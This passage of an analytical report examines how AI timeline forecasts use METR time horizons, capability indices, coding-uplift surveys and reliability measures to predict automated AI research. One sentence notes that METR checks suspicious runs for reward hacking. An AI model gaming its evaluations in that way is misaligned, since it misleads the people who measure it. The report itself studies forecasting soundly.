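The best candidate for the outcome comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI, a capability score for Anthropic's models, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025. METR thought that AI had probably caused much of this acceleration but found no decisive evidence.

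Reading these two dates as a lead of more than a year would be a mistake, because AECI measures what models can do, not how much of the research they carry out. The two accelerations may also have different causes, and one pair of events would not establish a pattern even if both dates were certain.

To be useful, an indicator's lead must also be longer than the time it takes to measure. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't evaluate every release. Its chart gained no new models between Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and the November update. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would have grown about 3.4 times in that gap, and an indicator that led by six months would have given no warning. METR's chart also covers only public models, while research automation would probably begin with models a company was still using only internally.

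### What depth adds to general capability

Forecasters already have measures of general capability, such as the ECI. Epoch AI calculates it with item-response theory, a statistical method that can compare students who took different exams. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. In a common version, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

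where a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the values together makes it possible to compare models that have taken different benchmarks, and to add harder benchmarks when models have solved the old ones.

The resulting score has no external unit, which Nguyen and Fithian regard as a tradeoff of combining so many benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, has an ECI of 150 (uncertainty interval 147 to 157), and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, has 161 (158 to 170). The 11-point difference does not correspond to any number of hours or steps.

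A general score can nevertheless help predict how agents will perform. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in two steps. They first extended the trend in a general score over time, then used the relation between that score and an agent benchmark to convert the result into a forecast for the benchmark. Suppose the general score rises by 10 points a year, and models 10 points apart usually differ by 20 percentage points on the agent benchmark. If the best agent now solves 50% of the tasks, the forecast for next year is 70%.

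Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods for predicting benchmark results, using 38 models. Some methods predicted the results directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others used one of these to predict a general score, then used that score to predict the results. One such score was the first principal component of the benchmark results, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. Another was an Elo rating, which is calculated from people's choices between the answers of competing models. The final forecasts used release date to predict Elo rating, and Elo rating to predict agent benchmark results.

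The method predicted that at the beginning of 2026, simple, general-purpose agents would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and the best agents would score 87%. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread, put the best score at 75%. In November, Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast for the best agents was several points too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had worried that it might be too cautious because it ignored gains from letting models reason for longer. The 54% forecast was for agents with little tuning, so the top scores don't test it directly, but they exceed it by enough to suggest that it was too low.

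Two-step forecasting does not require the general score to be a leading indicator. A model's Elo rating and its benchmark result describe the same model at the same time, and the forecast looks ahead only by extending the trend in Elo. A measure of depth could replace the Elo rating or be used with it. If depth added information, using both would produce smaller errors when forecasters tested the method on past models. Pimpale and colleagues did not include a measure of depth among their predictors.

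A strong correlation between depth and the outcome would not be enough. Take a hypothetical example in which depth and the general score have a correlation of 0.9, the general score and the outcome also have a correlation of 0.9, and depth and the outcome have a correlation of 0.85. The partial correlation is what remains between depth and the outcome after one removes the part of each that the general score predicts. Writing d for depth, g for the general score and o for the outcome, it is

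(r_do − r_dg × r_go) / √((1 − r_dg²)(1 − r_go²))

which here is (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or 0.21. The general score alone explains 81% of the variation in the outcome, and adding depth raises this only to about 82%. The result is sensitive to small changes in the correlation between depth and the outcome:

| Correlation of depth with the outcome | Partial correlation | Variation explained by both scores |
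|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0 | 81% |
| 0.85 | 0.21 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 85% |

Forecasters have too few models to distinguish these rows. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis used 26 models, and with that many, a partial correlation of 0.21 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.56. Reliably detecting a correlation of that size would take about 175 models, and more in practice, because models from the same developer resemble one another.

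Errors in the general score would also make depth look more useful than it is. If the ECI underrates a model that is good at everything, the model's depth score may reflect some of the ability the ECI missed. Depth would then seem to add information that a more accurate general score would already include. Differences in release date can also exaggerate depth's usefulness. Nearly every capability has risen since 2019, so comparing models from 2020 with models from 2026 produces a high correlation between almost any two scores. Comparing models released within a few months of each other is a better test.

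The closest thing to a real test gave a discouraging result for time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian also used the same successes and failures to calculate a plain ability score for each model, without converting it to human hours. After rescaling, these scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's published horizons, so a time horizon contains hardly any information that the ability score lacks. However, both measures come from METR's tasks, so the ability score may itself reflect reasoning depth. The result leaves open whether long software tasks measure something that a broader score such as the ECI misses.

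Another indicator could add some information to the ECI, because even the two models with the highest ECI scores fell short in Hong's tests on real office work. Time horizon can add that information only if someone measures it independently of the ECI. Some forecasters now estimate horizons from the ECI for models that METR has not tested, but these estimates only convert ECI scores into different units, so they can't improve on the ECI.

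### Training on the measure

The relation between how long a task takes humans and how often models succeed at it has been fairly stable so far. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which lets success fall at a different rate for each model as tasks get longer, with one that uses the same rate for every model. The shared rate predicted success on new tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. The models range from early language models to Claude Mythos Preview, so large changes in how developers build and train models do not seem to have changed that rate much.

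However, that stability is within METR's tasks, and the way developers now train models could weaken the link between those tasks and other work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, which requires a quick and dependable way to score each attempt. METR's tasks can be scored this way because a program checks the result, and so can LongCoT's problems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

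The gains from training on verifiable tasks are real. A model that learns to debug large programs can also debug them for a research team, and research engineers do a lot of this kind of work. But the measured time horizon may now rise faster than ability at other research work. A 12-hour horizon could then indicate less progress towards research automation in a model trained heavily on verifiable tasks than in a model without that training.

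In January, *METR Time Horizons* attributed much of the recent speed to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning. It expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that spending made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. By November, METR's estimate was still about 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared in its data.

Developers can also influence the measure by training models on the particular skills it tests, sometimes without intending to. shash42 (2025) objected in *How to game the METR plot* that large claims about progress rested on only 14 tasks near the leading models' horizons. If training happened to teach a model to solve three more of the 14, its success rate in that range would rise by 21 percentage points. METR had published information about its tasks, so a developer could see which skills they required and collect training data for them.

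A small set of tasks can also produce odd results without any gaming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours long, which pulled down the fitted curve.

METR partly protects against this by keeping some tasks private, requiring companies that run open models for it to store none of the data, and checking suspicious runs for reward hacking. Its later suites are also larger. Keeping tasks private can prevent a developer from training on those exact tasks, but not from training on thousands of similar ones.

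Comparing benchmark-based estimates with data from companies' own work may be the best way to detect a weakening link between the two. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from the ECI with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. Naam put the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ECI-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

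Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Forecasters could correct for a constant gap between benchmark hours and hours of real work by dividing every horizon by the same number, but if this difference in growth continues, no fixed conversion will hold for long.

The comparison covers only four months of data from one company. Naam reconstructed the benchmark horizons from the ECI instead of using METR measurements, and Naam's article discusses the objection that the ECI may be the wrong basis for them. Employees may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete, which would shorten the internal horizon for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. If employees hand over harder work as models improve, success rates will understate the progress.

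LongCoT has no comparable data from outside the benchmark, but developers could use its five subjects to test whether training on it improves depth in general. They could train a model on the chess and logic problems and test it on the chemistry ones. If its chemistry scores rose while its accuracy on single chemistry steps stayed the same, the training would probably have improved its ability to carry out long reasoning, not just its skill at chess and logic.

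## How timeline models have used task length and reliability

Forecasters used task length to estimate AI timelines before anyone had measured a time horizon. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model that could do the work of a human brain. One input was the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much a model has to do in training before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run research projects might have to work for the equivalent of months for each piece of feedback.

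Cotra considered horizon lengths from about a second to decades. The computing power needed for training rises in proportion, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much computing power. If effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year, the longer horizon delays the forecast date by three years. If effective compute only triples each year, the delay is more than six years. Cotra's median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

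Cotra's horizon was a guess about what training would require. METR's time horizon measures finished models, so forecasters could extend a trend in the data. They still had to guess how long a horizon would be enough.

### The AI 2027 method

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the calculations behind that date. It forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer but 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

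Their simpler method starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had estimated at 15 minutes. They chose an 80% success rate because models' skills are more uneven than people's, so a model that succeeds half the time overall may fail completely at some necessary tasks. They thought models of the time might need a rate above 90%, but expected later ones to have more even skills. The exact rate matters less than it seems, because a forecaster who wants more reliability can require a longer horizon instead.

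The next input is the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was six months for real work. His median on METR's tasks was 10 years, because those tasks are cleaner than real work and the people METR timed were not the best engineers working under strong incentives. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. If the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, it would take more than five years to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half.

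The 4.5-month doubling time was a compromise between longer and shorter estimates. METR estimated that task horizons had doubled every seven months over the long run and about every three and a half months from 2024 onwards. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons had doubled every two and a half months.

The last major input is whether that pace changes. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it stays the same, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes g times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

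d × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

months. The table applies this to both forecasters' median requirements, counting a working year as 2,000 hours, as they did.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each doubling 10% faster | Steady pace | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 29 months | 45 months | 71 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |

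If the doubling time stays constant, Lifland's longer horizon requirement delays the superhuman coder by more than two years. If doublings speed up, it adds only eight months. When the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction g of the time the previous one took, the total time approaches d/(1 − g) as doublings accumulate. Here that limit is 45 months, so every finite horizon, even one of a million years, would be reached by December 2028. How much the required horizon affects the forecast therefore depends largely on whether doublings are assumed to speed up.

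Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release. They also let AI assistance speed up research along the way. With Lifland's inputs, the simulation gave a median of August 2027. A revision in May moved the median to February 2029. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research accounted for about 13 months of the change. Another five months came from making acceleration less likely at the start and more likely at long horizons.

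Lifland put more weight on a second method, which treats time horizon as one obstacle among several. It estimates when models will master RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between the benchmark's tasks and real work. Lifland estimated 18 months for time horizon, which was the largest gap in his forecast, and six for working without externally provided feedback, such as ready-made tests. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch considered feedback the larger obstacle, estimating 18 months for it and about 13 for time horizon.

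### Whether each doubling comes faster

The trend in task length might accelerate for two reasons. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Also, an AI system that outperformed people at every length would have no finite horizon, so a trend that leads to such a system must eventually accelerate. But Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure that the first argument applies to AI, because models had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

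The arithmetic of step reliability does not by itself imply acceleration, because it gives no reason to expect the tenth halving of the error rate to be easier than the first. Progress would accelerate if models learned to catch nearly all their own mistakes, because task length would then matter less and less.

The AI Futures Project kept the assumption when it rebuilt its model in December 2025. The new version predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the model, time horizon depends on effective compute instead of calendar time, so horizons grow more slowly if chip production or hiring slows, and faster as AI contributes to research.

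These changes put the median date for full coding automation about three to five years later than in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and said the modelling changes had affected its views more than new evidence had. Since the data had changed little, the size of the shift shows that the original date depended heavily on the model's structure.

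Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who co-wrote the original time horizon paper, objected that the new model was still highly sensitive to how quickly the doublings speed up, and that there was little data on this. Changing that one parameter could move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. One of the model's developers replied that a constant doubling time gave 2035 with their own settings, but put little weight on that figure because it also depended on the required horizon, which is disputed too.

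The lack of data is a serious problem because acceleration is hard to detect early. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, three doublings take 13.5 months at a steady pace and 12.2 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before. That 1.3-month difference is smaller than the two and a half months between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. By the sixteenth doubling, the two assumptions give dates about three years apart. Forecasters who wait for the data to show which assumption is right will have used up much of the warning time.

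### From horizons to research taste and measured speed-up

The December 2025 model used time horizon only for its first stage, the automation of coding. The second stage, from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher, depends on research taste. Automated coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but each experiment still needs computing power, and better taste helps the company learn more from each one.

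*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved its forecasts earlier, mostly because of time horizon. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

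New measurements supported the faster doubling time, whereas Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon based on a reasonable but unmeasured judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. A cut from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast date forward by a little over six months at his new pace. If forecasters lower the requirement whenever a model impresses them, the same progress brings the date forward twice, once through the faster doubling time and once through the lower requirement.

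By August the group had begun to move away from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did, and that people strongly disagreed about how fast the doubling of horizons would speed up.

Kwa had pointed out that doubling a model's horizon does not double the share of work it automates, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Converting horizons into research speed would require knowing how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

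The new method starts from coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method tracks the growth of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival around May 2028.

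This moves the uncertainty from the endpoint to the starting point, which is the present coding uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an average of about 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, the result is 33 months for a present uplift of 1.2 and 13 months for an uplift of 4.

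Surveys also supplied much of the evidence for the growth rate. Anthropic's employees had reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 had doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. If employees exaggerated, the level of uplift would be distorted, but the trend would be distorted much less as long as the exaggeration stayed constant.

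*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives uplift the most weight, keeps time horizon as a second anchor because it is easier to measure, and adds AI companies' revenue as a third. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

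### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the group announced much shorter timelines. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's progress was about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74.

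Making employees 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of less than 1.7, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

Even in its most aggressive forecast, which used Kokotajlo's inputs from August, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several simpler methods and a version of the model that kept only the simulated futures consistent with the new estimate.

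| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
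| Keep only the full model's runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |

The two dates in the first row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Those in the fourth row depend on whether one accepts employees' reports or assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep improving its own software without more hardware. Lifland and colleagues inferred the date for a superhuman researcher from that prediction.

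None of the five simple methods starts from time horizon. After considering all the evidence, every forecaster in the group expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had the shortest timelines of the group, and his previous median was the start of 2029.

The February date deserves the least weight. When a model assigns less than a 4% chance to something that then seems to have happened, its structure or inputs may be wrong. Keeping only the matching runs assumes that the model was right and the true parameters happened to be unusual. In the typical matching run, AI systems already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which helps explain the early date. Also requiring runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower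 than in most runs that match only the November figure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

The simple methods avoid this problem, but they share much of their evidence. METR's assessment and the reports of uplift and automation all concern one company, Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the lower end, the same logarithmic calculation gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

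### A worked extrapolation

The uplift methods have a short history, while METR's chart goes back to 2019. A simple extrapolation from the chart shows how much the two approaches now differ and which assumptions about reliability cause the difference.

If the 50% horizon starts at 40 hours, the working week that Faisal reported for models such as GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, it has to grow 50-fold to reach 2,000 hours, a working year. That is about 5.6 doublings. They would take 20 months at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, ending in mid-2028, or 40 months at the old pace of seven months per doubling, ending in early 2030.

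A company that wants to replace its engineers would need more than a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, near the top of the range in Zhao's refits of METR's data, then the current 80% horizon is 4 hours and the target is 500 times longer. Reaching the target would then take 3.3 more doublings than it would at 50% reliability, or 12 more months at the faster pace. With a fourfold gap, it would take 7 more months.

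Naam estimated a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work. Closing it would take another 5 doublings, or 18 months. Naam compared horizons at the same success rate, so adding this time doesn't double-count the effect of requiring a stricter success rate.

| Target: a 2,000-hour horizon | Growth needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on benchmarks | 50-fold | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
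| 80% success on benchmarks | 500-fold | 32 months (mid-2029) | 63 months (early 2032) |
| 80% success on real work | 16,500-fold | 50 months (early 2031) | 98 months (early 2035) |

The dates range from mid-2028 to early 2035 even with no disagreement about how well current models do on METR's tasks. An error in the starting horizon would matter less. Even the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would move these dates by about four months at the faster pace and eight months at the slower one.

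Kwa's objection applies here too. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 14 doublings in the bottom row take 28 months instead of 50, and the date is early 2029. That is earlier than the middle row's date at a steady pace, even though the target is 33 times harder. The real-work gap might also shrink as models improve, in which case the full 18 months would be too much. Or it might keep growing, as Naam found it did between June and October.

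The middle row matches the requirement Kokotajlo set in April for an Automated Coder, an 80% horizon of one year. A superhuman AI researcher would also need research taste. In July, Wiblin (2026) cautioned in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that coding is only one part of AI research, and that it takes up less of the staff's time as AI takes it over. Messier work could lag by many years. On the other hand, the table ignores any help that AI gives to research along the way, which drives the November forecasts.

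### The record so far

Forecasts based on time horizon have had a mixed record, with errors in both directions. A commenter in tdo's forum thread noted that the accelerating curve on a graph from *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. METR's figure for what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 42 minutes. However, Lifland and Jurkovic's median inputs would have produced a less steep curve, reaching a little over an hour by the end of 2025.

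Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was disappointed with progress in 2025 and lengthened his timelines just before progress sped up. At the start of that year he saw about a 25% chance of fully automated AI R&D by the start of 2029. In August, after the release of GPT-5, he cut this to about 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought heavy spending on reinforcement learning might already have produced a 50% horizon of 8 hours, but GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

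Greenblatt expected horizons to keep doubling about every 170 days. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so at that pace models would reach one month, or about 167 working hours, in four years. After that milestone, he expected it to take about two more years before AI could fully automate research engineering, and perhaps 3 to 18 months more for the rest of AI research.

His 170-day pace implied an 80% horizon of 3 hours around December 2026. Most forecasters on a panel that included Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, also expected 3 hours by the end of the year. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models reached that level in April. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year, a forecast that seemed on track in October. He said his forecasts were too slow because he was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would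 last, so he had guessed about halfway between the old and new trends.

Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, because this would require a doubling every 96 days. If METR's trend of doubling every 3.6 months continues from 3 hours in April 2026, the 80% horizon would reach one month at almost exactly that date.

Cotra made a similar error in January 2026, when the best measured horizon at 50% success was about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

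By March, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, it had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that models' horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if researchers could still measure horizons that long.

The November figure of about 40 hours falls between the two forecasts. It is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast, which makes that forecast too low, but not wildly so. Passing 100 hours would take another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the current pace. Unless models that METR has not yet tested are far ahead, the March revision went too far. However, both the November figure and the 12-hour estimate that prompted the revision are very uncertain.

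Forecasters have had even less success predicting what a given horizon would mean for research. Greenblatt thought that AI R&D might start to speed up substantially once models had an 80% horizon of one month. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had already doubled by October 2026, when the best public models had a 50% horizon of about a week. Those models' 80% horizon was probably between 4 and 10 hours, or 17 to 42 times shorter than Greenblatt's threshold. Anthropic's internal models may have been better than the public ones, and METR's estimate may be too high. But if the estimate is roughly right, AI began to speed up research well before it could reliably finish month-long tasks, perhaps because people can divide much of that research into shorter pieces.

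## The argument that reliable depth is the binding constraint

AI may already speed up research when people divide the work into short pieces. On one view, AI systems can't yet run whole projects because they can't join the pieces together reliably. The argument for this view has four premises:

- Long projects break into steps that models can already do one at a time.
- Most failures on long projects come from chaining those steps together.
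- Reliability that models gain in one field carries over to others.
- Nothing cheap substitutes for reliability.

If all four are true, the growth of reasoning depth should indicate when models will be able to run long projects in any field. But if some steps need skills that models lack, chaining steps more reliably won't be enough. If reliability doesn't carry over from one field to another, a trend in software is weak evidence about other work. And if there is an easy substitute for reliability, long projects could become feasible well before models are reliable enough to do them unaided.

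METR wrote in March 2025 that agents often seemed to struggle more with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. The best models of the time completed nearly all tasks that took people less than 4 minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about 4 hours. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) similarly argue that the main obstacle to using agents in practice is that models are much better at single steps than agents are at reliably finishing long tasks.

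METR's success rates do not show that models fail long tasks because they have to chain many steps together, since missing skills would also make them fail more often on long tasks. Repeating a task helps to tell the two causes apart, because random slips occur at different steps each time, while a missing skill stops the model at the same step.

METR also assumed that reliability carries over between fields when it predicted that general-purpose agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years. It found similar trends in several subsets of its tasks, including messier ones, but most of these were software tasks. It later estimated that agents could do only far shorter tasks when the tasks required looking at a screen. Better evidence may be hard to get. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an Asterisk discussion with the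 Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the other participant pointed out that good tests of transfer are lacking because outsiders don't know what companies trained their models on.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, gave a reason to think that reliability has no shortcut. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that progress on such systems is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each further nine, he said, takes the same amount of work. His team at Tesla added two or three nines in about five years. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, yet he considered self-driving far from finished more than a decade later.

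Karpathy argued for longer timelines on the grounds that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He applied this to tasks in which failure can do serious harm, including writing production software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's data. But if each nine takes the same amount of work, the length of the tasks a system can complete reliably grows exponentially with that work.

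Each additional nine of reliability cuts the failure rate tenfold, which makes the 50% horizon about ten times longer if the error rate is constant within a task. If developers do the same amount of work each year, the horizon therefore grows by the same factor each year. Tesla's two or three nines in five years correspond to the horizon doubling every six to nine months, a range that includes METR's original estimate of seven months for AI agents. At METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, adding a nine takes a year.

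Karpathy's argument is therefore compatible with METR's trend, and whether it implies long timelines depends on how many nines a job requires. Going from 90% to 99.999% means adding four nines, which would take four years at METR's latest pace or almost eight at the original one. In *New Paper*, a post about their research on agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also expect each nine to be about as hard as the last. They think high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five nines before unreliability stops being a problem, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there.

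Each additional nine of reliability would take longer to reach if agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, as the Weibull fits to METR's data suggest. With a Weibull shape parameter (k) of 0.6, cutting the failure rate on short tasks tenfold requires a time horizon about 46 times as long, compared with 10 times if the risk of failure stayed constant during a task. At METR's latest pace, a 46-fold increase would take about 20 months.

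Karpathy does not accept all of the four-premise argument. When host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that language models already have the general understanding that self-driving teams spent years building, Karpathy replied that the models still have many gaps and do not automatically get "magical generalization". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had said that missing nines of reliability held agents back. In May 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this was probably wrong, and that agents struggled more with missing context and with the scope of tasks, such as complex changes across many files.

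### Reliability as distinct from capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable. It defines reliability more broadly than the chance of getting a step right. A reliable agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, and can tell when it is likely to fail. The paper averages these three qualities into an overall score and separately scores safety, meaning how often and how badly an agent breaks rules.

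The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. From τ-bench, they used 26 airline customer-service tasks whose answers other researchers had checked. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked agents how confident they were in their work.

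For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if every attempt at a task has the same result and 0 if half succeed, so an agent that always fails scores as perfectly consistent. An early version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so the consistency scores of 30% to 75% in the researchers' post were too low.

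In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which gives the corrected results, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents got better at estimating their average success rate, but their consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

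GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

The gap between accuracy and reliability looks smaller when measured in nines. The least accurate agent fails about 4 times as often as the most accurate, while one minus the reliability score is about 2.4 times as high for the least reliable agent as for the most reliable. Reliability also follows accuracy closely, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the tracker's 15 agents. The three agents with an accuracy of 79% or 80% all have reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.86. A forecaster who already knows an agent's accuracy would learn little from its overall reliability.

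Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is redundant with capability only near perfect accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can otherwise fail in very different ways. Outcome consistency supports this argument better than the overall reliability score does, since its correlation with accuracy is only about 0.43.

Consistency also helps to distinguish random slips from missing skills. The tracker's most reliable agent has an accuracy of 75% and an outcome consistency of 0.83. If it had a 75% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its consistency would be only about 0.39. The actual figures imply that after failing a task, it would succeed on a fresh attempt only about one time in five, so most of its failures do not look like random slips. However, the researchers turned down the models' randomness where they could, which makes repeated failures more common.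 Depth could also cause repeated failures, because a model will almost always fail a long enough chain of steps.

### Decomposition and voting

Repeating each step and taking a vote may be a cheap substitute for reliability. If three independent attempts each have a 1% chance of error, at least two of them fail with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

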